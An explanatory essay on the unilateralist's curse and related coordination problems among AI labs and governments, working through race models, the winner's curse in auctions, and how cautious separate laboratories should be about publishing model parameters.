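# The unilateralist's curse and other coordination costs of decentralized AI strategy

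## Many independent actors in AI strategy, and the four costs of acting separately

AI strategy is the set of major choices about advanced artificial intelligence: how fast to build it, who may use it, which dangers to study, what to tell the public and what to forbid. No single body makes these choices for everyone. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta build the systems. Foundations and private donors pay for research into the dangers, and universities, think tanks and independent groups carry it out. Campaigners press for a halt or for fewer rules. Governments regulate, subsidize and buy. Most of these actors say they work for the common good, and many surely do, but their separate decisions can add up to harm or waste that none of them wanted. Philosophers call one way this happens the unilateralist's curse. When any one member of a group can take a step that affects everybody,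 the group takes such steps too often, because the member with the most optimistic estimate decides for all.

By the summer of 2026, many different actors were trying to shape AI strategy. By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories work for competing firms, one of which, OpenAI, helped shape the wording. Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause. The White House had become a gatekeeper for the industry after Anthropic disclosed in April that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for nearly two decades. Company heads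 also write about policy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared political institutions to a wise but ponderous tree that needs a full day to say hello. Funding also comes from many sources. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, lists seven organizations that made or recommended gifts to support it.

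Acting separately has four costs. One is the unilateralist's curse, in which one actor does what most of the others think unwise. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of a sports team planning a surprise party for its coach. One player thinks it would be more fun to tell the coach beforehand, and does so although the rest of the team disagrees. In a more serious example, any one of twenty advanced nations could cool the planet by spraying aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead, and the average temperature drops by almost a degree.

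One cost of acting separately is duplicated effort. At least five works from 2025 and 2026 model the race for advanced AI as a game between two players. In a footnote to one of them, the LessWrong forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the author admits to not having read all the papers that make a similar point and to having had an AI model check how they compare. Nobody planned this overlap, but it isn't pure waste, since the five works do not all reach the same answer.

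Separate actors also send the public conflicting messages, which make it hard for a voter to tell whether there is an AI race at all, let alone whether to run it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan is titled "Winning the Race", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose aims do not quite match those of its users. In May 2026 the law professors Arbel and Tokson replied in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has no finish line and that a leader who speeds up mostly pulls the follower along. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters on Capitol Hill that slowing down as models grow more capable was "in everyone's interest".

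The fourth cost arises when developers release capabilities without regard to one another's timing. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. The company said little about its methods, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked at scale. Four months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek, having mastered the approach, released R1. Arbel and Tokson treat R1's release as largely a consequence of o1's. The dates are consistent with this but don't prove it, since DeepSeek may have been well on its way already. Either way, OpenAI alone decided when to release o1, even though a release changes every other developer's plans.

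### One release, three causes

Greed explains some of this, but the same bad outcome can come from honest mistakes about what is good, disagreement over values, or conflicting interests. Writers on AI often fail to distinguish these causes.

Suppose five laboratories have each trained a model that finds security flaws in software. Each can publish its model's parameters, which would let anyone run or modify the model. Nobody could undo the release. Defenders would use the model to repair systems, and intruders would use it to break in. Four laboratories do not publish, but the fifth does.

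Suppose all five laboratories want as few successful break-ins as possible over the next few years. None of them knows the true effect of publishing, so each relies on its own tests. The fifth laboratory's tests happen to miss an easy way to remove the safeguards, so it publishes in the mistaken belief that this will reduce break-ins. Bostrom and colleagues analyze this case. In their model, everyone acts for the common good and nobody is biased toward action. The actors' estimates vary around the truth, and whoever has the most favorable one determines whether the action happens.

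Even if the five agreed on every forecast, including how many hospitals would lose their records in the first year, the fifth might still publish because it thinks a few companies controlling such tools would be worse than the harm to hospitals. Nobody would have made a factual mistake. The model of the curse fits this case less well because it assumes everyone is estimating the same true value, and people who weigh freedom against safety differently may not share one. As in the model, though, the most extreme member still decides for the rest.

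Finally, suppose the fifth laboratory shares the others' forecasts and values but fears losing. All five would be content if none published. But the first to publish will win the outside programmers and the customers, and the fifth expects a rival to move next month, so it goes ahead with a release it believes to be harmful. This is a race, in which each actor gains by moving first, though all would prefer that everyone moved slowly. A laboratory may also want the lead because it trusts itself with powerful AI more than it trusts its competitors, and two laboratories that think this way will race as hard as two that want only profit.

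The remedy depends on the cause. If the fifth laboratory is making an honest error, seeing the other four's test results will probably reveal the hole in its own testing, and it will hold back. If its values differ, it will agree with the results and still publish, unless a procedure that binds the losing side, such as a law or a vote, stops it. In a race, news from the other laboratories can make things worse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which knowing too much about a rival's progress raises the risk of disaster, because the teams skimp on safety. A smaller prize for coming first helps in a race, as does solid assurance that the others are holding back too.

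Sharing information has limits even when the problem is error rather than differing values. The actors may not know who else is in a position to act. The information itself may be dangerous, as instructions for removing safeguards would be. Bostrom and colleagues also note that people often still disagree after a thorough briefing and a long discussion, and an outsider can then hardly tell whether the remaining disagreement comes from a mistake or a difference in values.

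Stated reasons are also a poor guide to an actor's motives. One actor can block collective action as well as act alone, as when any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution. Some vetoes presumably serve national interests and others may reflect a different estimate of the common good, but governments tend to defend both in the language of the common good. The United States, for example, said its 2011 veto of a resolution on Israeli settlements protected peace talks. A laboratory that publishes under competitive pressure will likewise say that openness benefits everyone, and may believe it. A better test is to ask which of these would have changed its decision: new evidence, a vote against it, or a promise from its rivals that it could verify.

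### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Those who think that nobody can stop racing usually appeal to the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. The police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both betray. In the AI version, racing replaces betrayal and pausing replaces silence. Each player's best outcome is to race while the other pauses, followed by both pausing, then both racing, and finally pausing while the other races.

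Axios called the laboratories' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone may be safer slowing together, while any laboratory or country that slows alone risks defeat. That description doesn't establish a prisoner's dilemma, because it also fits the stag hunt, in which two hunters can bring down a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. A hunter should go for the rabbit if he expects his partner to wander off, but he has no reason to if he trusts his partner. The games differ in that a laboratory certain its rivals had stopped would still race in a prisoner's dilemma but would stop in a stag hunt.

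Abraham and colleagues show how the answer depends on the stakes. In their model, two countries each choose a cautious or a hasty path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for people at most mental work that matters to the economy or the military. The first to arrive gets A and the other gets a smaller amount B. If both take the same path, each has an even chance of arriving first. A cautious country facing a hasty one has a lower chance, x. If either is hasty, both lose c, which represents catastrophe. Compared with both being cautious, a country that is hasty while the other is cautious therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c.

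If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain from haste is 2. When both countries are cautious, each expects 6. If only one is hasty, it expects 8 − c. With c = 1 that is 7, so each is tempted to defect and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With c = 3 it is 5, so a country that trusts its rival to be cautious will stay cautious too. If the rival is hasty, however, a cautious country expects 4 − c and a hasty one 6 − c. Haste is then better by 2 whatever the size of the catastrophe, because the catastrophe threatens both countries either way.

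*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the same reasoning to derive a threshold. If winning is worth W, losing control of the AI costs D, and the chance of losing control is q, then racing against a rival who has paused is worth (1 − q)W − qD. Pausing together is worth zero, so pausing is the better reply to a pause once q exceeds W/(W + D). If D is nine times W, the threshold is 10%; if it is 99 times W, 1%. The post responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who, it reports, had put the threshold "well north of 50%". Ash argued that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building AGI and "firing" it are one act, which leaves no room for retaliation. A reader's comment under the post makes the stronger objection that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure aging may value winning very highly, and if W equals D the threshold rises to 50%.

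Katzke and Futerman (2025) earlier called the contest a trust dilemma, arguing that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) attractive also make it extremely dangerous. Roussel and colleagues build a fuller version, in which a winner that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe and a winner that pauses runs none. If the rivals are evenly matched, the winner takes the whole prize and technical uncertainty is at the lower of the paper's two settings, their formulas imply a race when the harm from catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, the outcome depends on trust. Above that, each side should pause even if the other does not. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.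 Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that if a catastrophe would harm winner and loser alike, it drops out of each player's decision about when to deploy, so raising the stakes does not slow the race. He also finds that a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which rational players deploy at an expected loss. The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Tan notes that the RAND study describes the moment before a race begins, while he takes the rival's acceleration as given, and the catastrophe also cancels out in the RAND model when the rival is hasty. They differ on whether the rival might still hold back. Game theory cannot settle that, and none of these models measures what any government believes about the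 danger.

They also assume two players, where AI strategy has many. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a pause.

Other critics doubt that the race is worth winning. Grace's *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. Cities may compete to drag wooden horses through their gates without checking whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Arbel and Tokson add that talk of a race can produce one, as each side reads the other's investment as a threat. Grace's point seems more useful for policy, because people invoke the race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss coordination in advance, and neither follows from the fact that everyone is hurrying.

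If an actor would still be tempted to race after its rival paused, an agreement needs penalties. If not, verification may be enough. Actors can only estimate the harm a catastrophe would do, so evidence about the danger can turn one game into the other. Sharing that evidence can therefore help with a race, but Abraham and colleagues stress that even countries with aligned incentives need ways to check on each other.

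The four costs also differ in how much actors can repair by changing their minds later. Even a reversible mistake takes resources to undo, and it may do harm before anyone notices it.

| Cost | Usual cause | Must anyone be selfish? | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One actor does what most think unwise | Honest error, sometimes a difference in values | No | Not if the step publishes something, such as a model's parameters; otherwise at a price |
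| Several actors do the same work | Ignorance of one another's plans | No | The time and money are gone, though a second result can check the first |
| The public hears contradictory claims | Error, values or interests, often mixed | No, though selfish actors add to it | In part: speakers can correct a claim, but may not win back trust |
| Developers release capabilities without regard to each other's timing | A race, or ignorance of rivals' schedules | No; a race needs conflicting aims, which can be high-minded | A company can withdraw a model it hosts, but rivals keep what they learned from it |

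## How the unilateralist's curse works

Bostrom and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to describe groups like the five laboratories in the earlier example, four of which keep their AI parameters private while the fifth publishes them. In the model, each of N actors can carry out a project alone. The project has a true value V, the amount it would add to or subtract from the common good. Nobody knows V, so each actor relies on an estimate equal to V plus a random error, which is independent of the other actors' errors. An actor whose estimate is above zero goes ahead, and the rest do nothing. If a second actor also goes ahead, nothing further changes.

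V can be a measure of the common good rather than a sum of money. The 2013 working paper version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas) leaves open how individual well-being adds up to that good, and allows that the distribution of well-being may matter too. But the model requires that V be the same for everyone, and that every actor want the project if and only if V is positive.

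Suppose that publishing would do harm, with V = −1, and that laboratories' errors in estimating V follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The harm is then about as large as a laboratory's typical error. A laboratory publishes only if its error is greater than +1, which makes its estimate of V positive. This happens 15.9% of the time, so a laboratory deciding alone holds back 84.1% of the time.

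With five laboratories, the parameters stay private only if all five hold back. Because the errors are independent, the chances multiply, and 0.841 multiplied by itself five times over is 0.422. In the other 57.8% of cases at least one laboratory publishes. If F(x) stands for the chance that an error is below x, the probability that somebody carries out a harmful project is

1 − F(−V)^N

Each laboratory is as careful in a group of five as it was alone, but five laboratories have more chances to make a large error than one does.

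| Number of actors | Chance that at least one carries out a project with V = −1 | Average of the highest estimate in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | −1.00 |
| 2 | 29.2% | −0.44 |
| 4 | 49.9% | +0.03 |
| 5 | 57.8% | +0.16 |
| 10 | 82.2% | +0.54 |
| 20 | 96.8% | +0.87 |

Bostrom and colleagues describe the chance that someone undertakes a harmful project as passing 50% with four actors. It is just under 50% with four and passes it with five, but this doesn't affect the argument. The chance approaches certainty as N grows, with one exception noted in the 2013 version. If errors have an upper limit and the project's harm exceeds that limit, nobody will mistake the project for a good one, however large the group.

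The chance that at least one actor goes ahead also depends steeply on how bad the project is. With five actors, it is 84.2% at V = −0.5, 10.9% at −2 and 0.7% at −3. The expected loss, which is this chance multiplied by the harm, is largest near V = −1 for five actors. So most of the curse's damage comes from projects that are about as bad as the typical error in people's estimates of them. When the evidence is decent, almost no one mistakes an outright catastrophe for a good project.

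In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument and asks where it matters in practice. One case he gives is tail risk, a small probability of extreme harm. Such disasters are so rare that estimates rest on theory rather than data, and different actors reach very different views. In the formula, this means a wider spread of errors. If the typical error triples from 1 to 3, the chance that at least one of five actors carries out a project with a true value of −3 rises from 0.7% to 57.8%.

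When the project is good, having more actors helps. At V = +1, a single actor wrongly holds back 15.9% of the time, but five independent actors all hold back about once in 10,000 cases. This is why Bostrom and colleagues concentrate on harmful projects. A group in which anyone can act will hardly ever miss a good project, but it will carry out many bad ones.

### The highest estimate decides

Each actor's estimate is right on average, at −1, but the highest estimate in a group tends to be too high because it usually has a large positive error. Among five actors, the highest estimate averages +0.16, as the last column of the table shows. The actor who holds it determines the outcome, and typically believes that a harmful project is mildly beneficial.

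Economists knew this pattern from auctions, where they call it the winner's curse. In 1971 three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, tried to explain why drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico had paid so poorly. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) sets out their reasoning. A tract holds the same oil whoever drills it, but each company's experts estimate the amount differently, some far too high and some too low. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so it tends to win when its experts have overestimated. Capen and his colleagues therefore thought a company that beat fifty others to a tract should feel ill about it. When oil companies bid for leases on Alaska's North Slope in 1969, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million.

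Max Bazerman and William Samuelson produced the effect in a classroom (*I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, 1983). Business students at Boston University bid in 48 auctions for jars of coins and paper clips, not knowing that each jar was worth $8. Their average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel and Levin, 2001) notes that the number of rivals had no significant effect on individual students' bids, but winning bids rose with it. The same thing happens with the five laboratories, none of which changes its behavior when the others appear.

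In Kagel and Levin's experiments, bidders who had taken part in at least one earlier session made an average profit of $4.32 per auction in groups of three or four. In groups of six or seven, the same bidders lost an average of $0.54, while fully rational bidders would have made $4.82. Evidence from real auctions is harder to interpret. Kagel and Levin point out that overbidding there usually has other possible explanations, and that oil companies might even have had a motive to spread the idea of the curse, since it could persuade rivals to bid less.

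The unilateralist's curse has the same structure as the winner's curse, with two differences. First, someone wins the prize in an ordinary auction, whereas a unilateral project goes ahead only if the highest estimate of its value is above zero. Second, a winning bidder pays for his own mistake. Kagel and Levin's bidders watched their balances shrink, and those who went bankrupt had to stop bidding. An actor who releases something harmful shares the harm with everyone else and may never notice the size of his error, so there is less reason to expect him to learn from it.

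### What the curse does not depend on

The first feature of the curse that Bostrom and colleagues list is that it does not require selfishness. Selfish actors can also do harm, according to the 2013 paper, either by wanting something that is bad for others or by overestimating their own gains. Overestimating its own gains is an ordinary mistake of judgment, and a company can make it in addition to any mistake about the common good.

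The errors are also symmetric, so an actor is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. If developers are too optimistic about their own products, even one developer acting alone will release too much, and Bostrom and colleagues treat that as a separate problem. Shared pessimism would only partly offset the curse. If all five laboratories underestimated the project by half a unit, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 57.8% to 29.2%, but with twenty such laboratories it would rise to 74.9%.

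The five laboratories also have good information as a group. If they had pooled their estimates and acted on the average, they would have published by mistake only 1.3% of the time, because independent errors largely cancel. In this sense the curse is the reverse of the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, the usual basis for defending majority voting. Adding members makes the average estimate more reliable and the highest estimate less reliable, so whether a larger group makes better or worse decisions depends on which of the two estimates determines its actions.

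The curse persists in a milder form when actors can undo the project. Bostrom and colleagues note that reversal takes resources and could lead to a tug-of-war, in which one actor repeatedly does what another undoes. Their model does not cover that contest. Presumably the side whose move takes fewer resources wins, whether or not it is right.

### When one refusal is enough

The last of the five features is the reverse of the others. In the spoiler case, a project needs every member's participation, so any one of them can block it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess Hel promises to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so Baldr stays in the underworld. A more ordinary example is a treaty that takes effect only when all its signatories ratify it.

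Suppose five governments must all ratify a beneficial treaty, with V = +1, and each ratifies if its own estimate is positive. The outcome then depends on the most pessimistic estimate. A government wrongly refuses if its error is below −1, which happens 15.9% of the time. All five ratify with probability 0.841^5, or 42.2%, so at least one blocks the treaty 57.8% of the time. With twenty governments, that rises to 96.8%. But requiring unanimity also guards against harmful treaties, since five independent governments would all approve one with V = −1 only about once in 10,000 cases.

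The figures match because the two cases describe the same situation. If the project is described as "keeping the parameters secret" instead of "publishing them", its value becomes +1, and it needs all five laboratories, so any one of them can spoil it. In both versions the group tends toward whatever outcome a single member can bring about, whether that is something happening or something failing to happen. Giving every member a veto therefore does not cure the curse. It leaves the group with too few good projects instead of too many bad ones, which makes sense only where bad projects are much worse than good ones are good, or much more common.

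### Loosening the assumptions

The actors in the model follow their own estimates without considering what it means that nobody else has acted. The LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* accepts the formula but objects that informal discussions often leave out this condition, which wrongly implies that the curse also applies to careful reasoners. Experiments suggest that most people don't adjust enough for others' inaction. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including scenario studies with elected policymakers, doctors and AI researchers. People who shared a goal but held different information often imposed an event that looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. Reluctance to bear sole responsibility for a bad outcome worked in the opposite direction. This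 was usually the weaker effect, but it did reduce the excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. A handful of AI laboratories arguably fits that description, in which case 57.8% is too high for them.

Independence is a less realistic assumption. Laboratories read the same papers, hire from the same universities and run many of the same tests, so a flaw in a popular test will mislead several of them at once. Suppose the correlation between any two laboratories' errors is 0.5, meaning half the variance of each error comes from a source they all share. The chance that at least one of the five publishes then falls to about 41%, roughly the same as for three independent laboratories. With twenty laboratories, the chance is about 65%, compared with 97% if their errors were independent. If all the errors are identical, the chance is 15.9%, the same as for a single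 laboratory.

| Correlation between errors | At least one of five estimates is positive | The average of the five is positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 9.8% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Correlated errors thus weaken both the curse and its remedy. Pooling five independent estimates of a project with V = −1 cuts the chance of a mistake from 57.8% to 1.3%, but with a correlation of 0.5 the pooled estimate is still wrong almost 10% of the time. Disagreement from other laboratories also becomes less informative. If four laboratories hold back because they trust the same faulty test, their agreement is little more evidence than a single opinion, and the fifth may have noticed the fault.

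### Who counts as an actor

The formula needs a value for N, which is often unknown. In their example of cooling the planet with aerosols, Bostrom and colleagues count twenty nations as able to act, but Armstrong thinks most cities could afford it. With 500 cities, a project at V = −3 would go ahead 49% of the time, even though any one city would misjudge it only about once in 740 cases. Yet Armstrong considers it very unlikely that a city would start such a program over the world's objections, because international agreements and long negotiations stand in the way. N should therefore count only the actors who could go ahead and whom nobody would stop, who may be far fewer than those with the means.

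Uncertainty about N also affects the risk. Suppose a laboratory thinks it equally likely that one other laboratory or nineteen others could publish. The chance of a harmful release at V = −1 is the average of 29.2% and 96.8%, or 63%. That is lower than the 85% chance with exactly eleven laboratories, the average of two and twenty. This is not much reassurance to the laboratory, because it does not know which situation it is in and needs a very different amount of caution in each.

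Bidders for oil leases faced the same difficulty. Kenneth Hendricks, Robert Porter and Bryan Boudreau found that companies on average lost money on tracts that attracted seven or more bids. Most tracts drew fewer than six. As Kagel and Levin report, the three economists favored the explanation that companies had allowed for the winner's curse but had expected fewer rivals. An actor who understands the curse can therefore still fall victim to it by underestimating the number of other actors.

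Counting only those who already have the means to act also introduces a bias. Training a leading AI model costs a great deal, and those who think the result would be harmful are less likely to pay for it. Bostrom and colleagues note, when discussing who should vote on a contested project, that some people lack the ability to carry it out only because they judged it a bad idea and stopped preparing. If five organizations consider a project with V = −1, and only those with a positive estimate build the capacity for it, the chance that somebody goes ahead is still 57.8%. But the average estimate among those who can now act is about +0.53, and an observer who polled only them would find unanimous support for a harmful project and no sign of a curse.

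### When acting is not the end of the matter

In the model, one actor's decision settles the outcome. Armstrong's main reservation is that society seldom works this way. His example is a researcher who uses a computer to find a promising malaria drug and sees a warning of possible side effects. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because many later stages of development exist to find such dangers. He thinks this even though many competitors are also screening molecules, which might seem to make the curse a reason to hold back.

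If every actor must pass two tests with independent errors before a project takes effect, the chance that at least one of five gets a project with V = −1 through falls from 57.8% to 12%. A project with V = +1 still gets through 99.8% of the time. This protection requires that the two tests fail for different reasons and that the later one come before the harm. Armstrong believes that future artificial intelligence lacks this protection because it combines extreme risks with weak regulation and a new technology. For example, a laboratory can run as many tests as it likes before publishing a model's parameters, but tests run after publication cannot prevent the harm.

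### When it matters who acts

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on campaigns about AI systems that might have minds, gives the core of the argument, which is that more actors make a project more likely but do not change its value. Bostrom and colleagues make the related assumption that V does not depend on who carries out the project. This is nearly true of a secret, because the information is the same whoever reveals it. It is much less true of a technology that one developer might release with good safeguards and another with none.

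Differences in care can make the curse worse than the average quality of judgment would suggest. For example, four thorough laboratories might make errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, while a hasty fifth makes errors with a standard deviation of 2. If V = −1, at least one of the thorough four publishes 8.8% of the time, and the hasty one publishes 30.9% of the time. The overall chance of a harmful release is 37%, and the hasty laboratory is among the publishers in more than four-fifths of those cases. It in effect decides for the others, because poor tests produce extreme estimates in both directions and extreme pessimism has no effect. If the hasty laboratory also has the weakest safeguards, its release is the worst version.

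The problem changes more fundamentally when each actor prefers its own version of the project. In Tan's model of the race to artificial general intelligence, whoever comes second receives almost nothing, so the value of deploying depends on who does it. It also depends on who deploys when laboratories want the lead only because they trust themselves more than their rivals. Suppose each laboratory values a release at −1 if a competitor makes it and at −0.4 if it makes the release itself. A laboratory that expects the others to hold back will also hold back. If it is sure that one of them will release, and that releasing first would make the rival's release pointless, it does better to release first, since −0.4 is better than −1.

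The formula does not predict such a release because its actors compare the project with nothing happening, whereas these laboratories compare it with a rival's release.

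## What a rational actor should do without consulting anyone

A laboratory that understands the unilateralist's curse can correct for much of it without talking to anyone. Its choice whether to publish its model's parameters matters only if no other laboratory publishes, so it should decide on the assumption that all the others will hold back. In the basic model, they hold back because their estimates of the value of publishing are low. The assumption therefore implies that four competent teams studied the same question and decided against publishing, and the laboratory should weigh their judgment along with its own before it acts.

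Bostrom and colleagues take the idea from auctions, where economists call it bid shading. A sensible oil company assumes that its bid for a tract will be the highest, which would mean that every rival's experts were less optimistic than its own. It lowers its estimate of the tract's value to account for this, then bases its bid on the lower figure.

The laboratory does not need to see the others' tests or know who they are, but it needs a rough idea of how many others there are. In the spoiler case, the same reasoning favors going along with the group. If a treaty needs five ratifications, a government's refusal changes the outcome only when the other four ratify, so a doubtful government should count their approval in the treaty's favor.

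This assumes that the others considered the act and decided against it. Some laboratories may not have published because they lacked the staff to prepare a release or never considered it. Their inaction is not evidence about whether publishing is wise.

### How high to set the bar

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious each actor should be in one simple case. The true value of a project follows a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so good and bad projects are equally common. Each actor's error in estimating that value follows the same curve. Everyone acts if their estimate exceeds a common threshold. The threshold that gives the group the highest average result is zero for a single actor, 0.54 for two actors, and 1 for four.

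A laboratory that considers only its own estimate of +1 for a project should believe the true value is about +0.5. Errors are as large as the real differences between projects, so half of a high estimate is typically luck. If the laboratory also assumes that three other laboratories had estimates below 1, the expected value falls to zero. At an estimate of exactly 1, publishing and holding back are therefore equally good.

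The table shows what the threshold does for four laboratories. A group that always knew the true value would average 0.40.

| Rule | Somebody publishes when V = −1 | Nobody publishes when V = +1 | Average result over all projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each publishes if its estimate is above 0 | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.23 |
| Each publishes if its estimate is above 1 | 8.8% | 6.3% | 0.33 |
| One laboratory decides for all, publishing if its estimate is above 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.28 |

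Even without communicating, four careful laboratories do better than any one of them would alone, whereas four naive ones do worse. But their caution makes them miss more good projects. They miss one in sixteen of those worth +1 and a larger share of those worth less.

These figures depend on the stated assumptions of Bostrom and colleagues that every actor knows how the value of projects varies and how large the errors are, that the errors are independent, and that every actor knows the others use the same threshold. If one of the four laboratories ignores the threshold and publishes on any positive estimate, the chance of a harmful release at V = −1 rises from 8.8% to 21.5%. If all four follow the threshold but their typical error is 1.5 rather than 1, the chance rises from 8.8% to about 32%. Correlated errors make the others' inaction weaker evidence and so lower the best threshold, to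 zero if all the errors are identical.

The right amount of caution also depends on how cautious everyone else is. With two laboratories, the best common threshold is 0.54. If one publishes on any positive estimate, its silence means that it found the project harmful, and the other's best threshold rises to about 0.84. If one would never publish, its silence means nothing, and the other should publish on any positive estimate. A laboratory with reckless competitors should therefore be more cautious than one with timid competitors, even though its restraint will make a difference less often.

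### When everyone reasons this way

Each actor's best rule depends on the others' rules, so a stable answer has to be an equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by switching alone. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) analyzes the equilibrium in juries that must be unanimous to convict. This is a spoiler case because any juror can block a conviction. A juror's vote matters only if the other eleven vote guilty, so a juror who leans toward innocence may conclude that they noticed something he missed, and vote guilty too. If enough jurors think this way, unanimity protects defendants less than it appears to, and the chance of convicting an innocent person may rise with the size of the jury. Austen-Smith and Banks had already found, in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, that voting on one's own impression need not be rational even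 when everyone wants the same verdict.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jury model leaves out discussion and mistrials. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds both. Because jurors in the original model don't talk to each other, it is a doubtful picture of a real jury, but it suits laboratories that decide separately.

To apply this reasoning to laboratories, suppose that publishing is equally likely to be good or bad. Each laboratory's impression is right 75% of the time, independently of the others. All of them want publication if it is more likely than not to be good, and they decide at the same time.

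Suppose there are five laboratories and each publishes whenever its impression is favorable. A laboratory with a favorable impression should put the odds that publishing is good at 3 to 1. But its choice changes the outcome only if the other four hold back, which means their impressions are unfavorable. Each unfavorable impression divides the odds by 3, leaving odds of 1 to 27, or a probability of less than 4%. The laboratory should therefore hold back despite its favorable impression. The same is true of the other four, so publishing whenever one's own impression is favorable is not an equilibrium.

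If laboratories hold back whatever they think, nobody can infer their impressions from their silence. A decisive laboratory with a favorable impression is then back at odds of 3 to 1, or 75% confidence, and should publish. Never publishing is therefore an equilibrium only if a single favorable impression is not enough to justify publication, for example if everyone agrees that publication requires 80% confidence.

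The answer lies between the two, with laboratories acting on a favorable impression only some of the time. Let r be the probability that a laboratory with a favorable impression publishes, and suppose that one with an unfavorable impression never does. A laboratory then stays silent with probability 1 − 0.75r if publishing is good and 1 − 0.25r if it is bad. Each will be willing to leave the matter to chance only if publishing and holding back look equally good to it, supposing that it is decisive. With 15 laboratories, this requires

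3 × [(1 − 0.75r) / (1 − 0.25r)]^14 = 1

The 3 comes from the laboratory's own favorable impression, and the bracket comes from the fact that none of the other 14 has published. The solution is r = 0.145, so a laboratory with a favorable impression publishes about 15% of the time.

At that rate, the chance that somebody publishes when publishing is bad is 42.6%, compared with 98.7% if all 15 followed their impressions. When publishing is good, the chance that nobody publishes is 17.7%.

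Adding more laboratories changes these figures very little, because each becomes less likely to act as the group grows. If m is the average number of laboratories that publish when publishing is bad, the average when it is good is 3m, since favorable impressions are then three times as common. In a very large group, the chance that nobody publishes is e^(−m) in the bad case and e^(−3m) in the good case. The condition for indifference becomes 3 × e^(−3m) / e^(−m) = 1, which gives m = 0.549. Somebody therefore publishes in 42% of bad cases (1 − e^(−0.549)), and nobody publishes in 19% of good cases (e^(−1.648)).

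If everyone is rational, a large group is no longer certain to carry out a bad project, but it still decides badly. Since good and bad cases are equally common, a very large group chooses wrongly about 31% of the time, and 15 laboratories do so about 30% of the time. One laboratory following its own impression would be wrong only 25% of the time, and a majority vote of all 15 would be wrong less than 2% of the time. The laboratories also have to know how many of them there are. If 15 laboratories each believe there are only five, each will publish on 43% of its favorable impressions, and at least one will publish in 82% of the bad cases.

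By contrast, four laboratories using a threshold did better than one because they had graded estimates, whereas the laboratories here have only a favorable or unfavorable impression. A threshold lets the group act only on the strongest estimates, which are the most reliable evidence that a project is good. Deciding by chance wastes information, because a laboratory that happens to publish knows no more than one that doesn't. Real evaluations do come in degrees, so the threshold model is probably more realistic on this point. But it assumes that extreme estimates are good evidence, and in practice an extreme estimate may come from a broken test.

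### What shared aims guarantee

McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, gives a general reason why rationality and the common good need not conflict. When everyone wants the same outcome, the plan that produces the best results on average is an equilibrium. Nobody can gain by departing from it, because a departure that was better for one would be better for all, and the plan would not have been the best. So wherever honest voting on one's own impression works well, rational voters have an equilibrium that works at least as well.

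In the example with 15 laboratories, one of the best plans that needs no exchange of information is to let a single laboratory follow its impression while the other 14 always hold back. The other 14 have no reason to deviate, because if the chosen laboratory holds back, its impression was unfavorable, and a second laboratory with a favorable impression faces even odds. The plan fails 25% of the time, and no other plan without communication does better. But somebody has to choose the laboratory, and 15 laboratories that have never spoken cannot all settle on the same one. If they can't tell themselves apart, the best they can do is the 30% failure rate calculated earlier.

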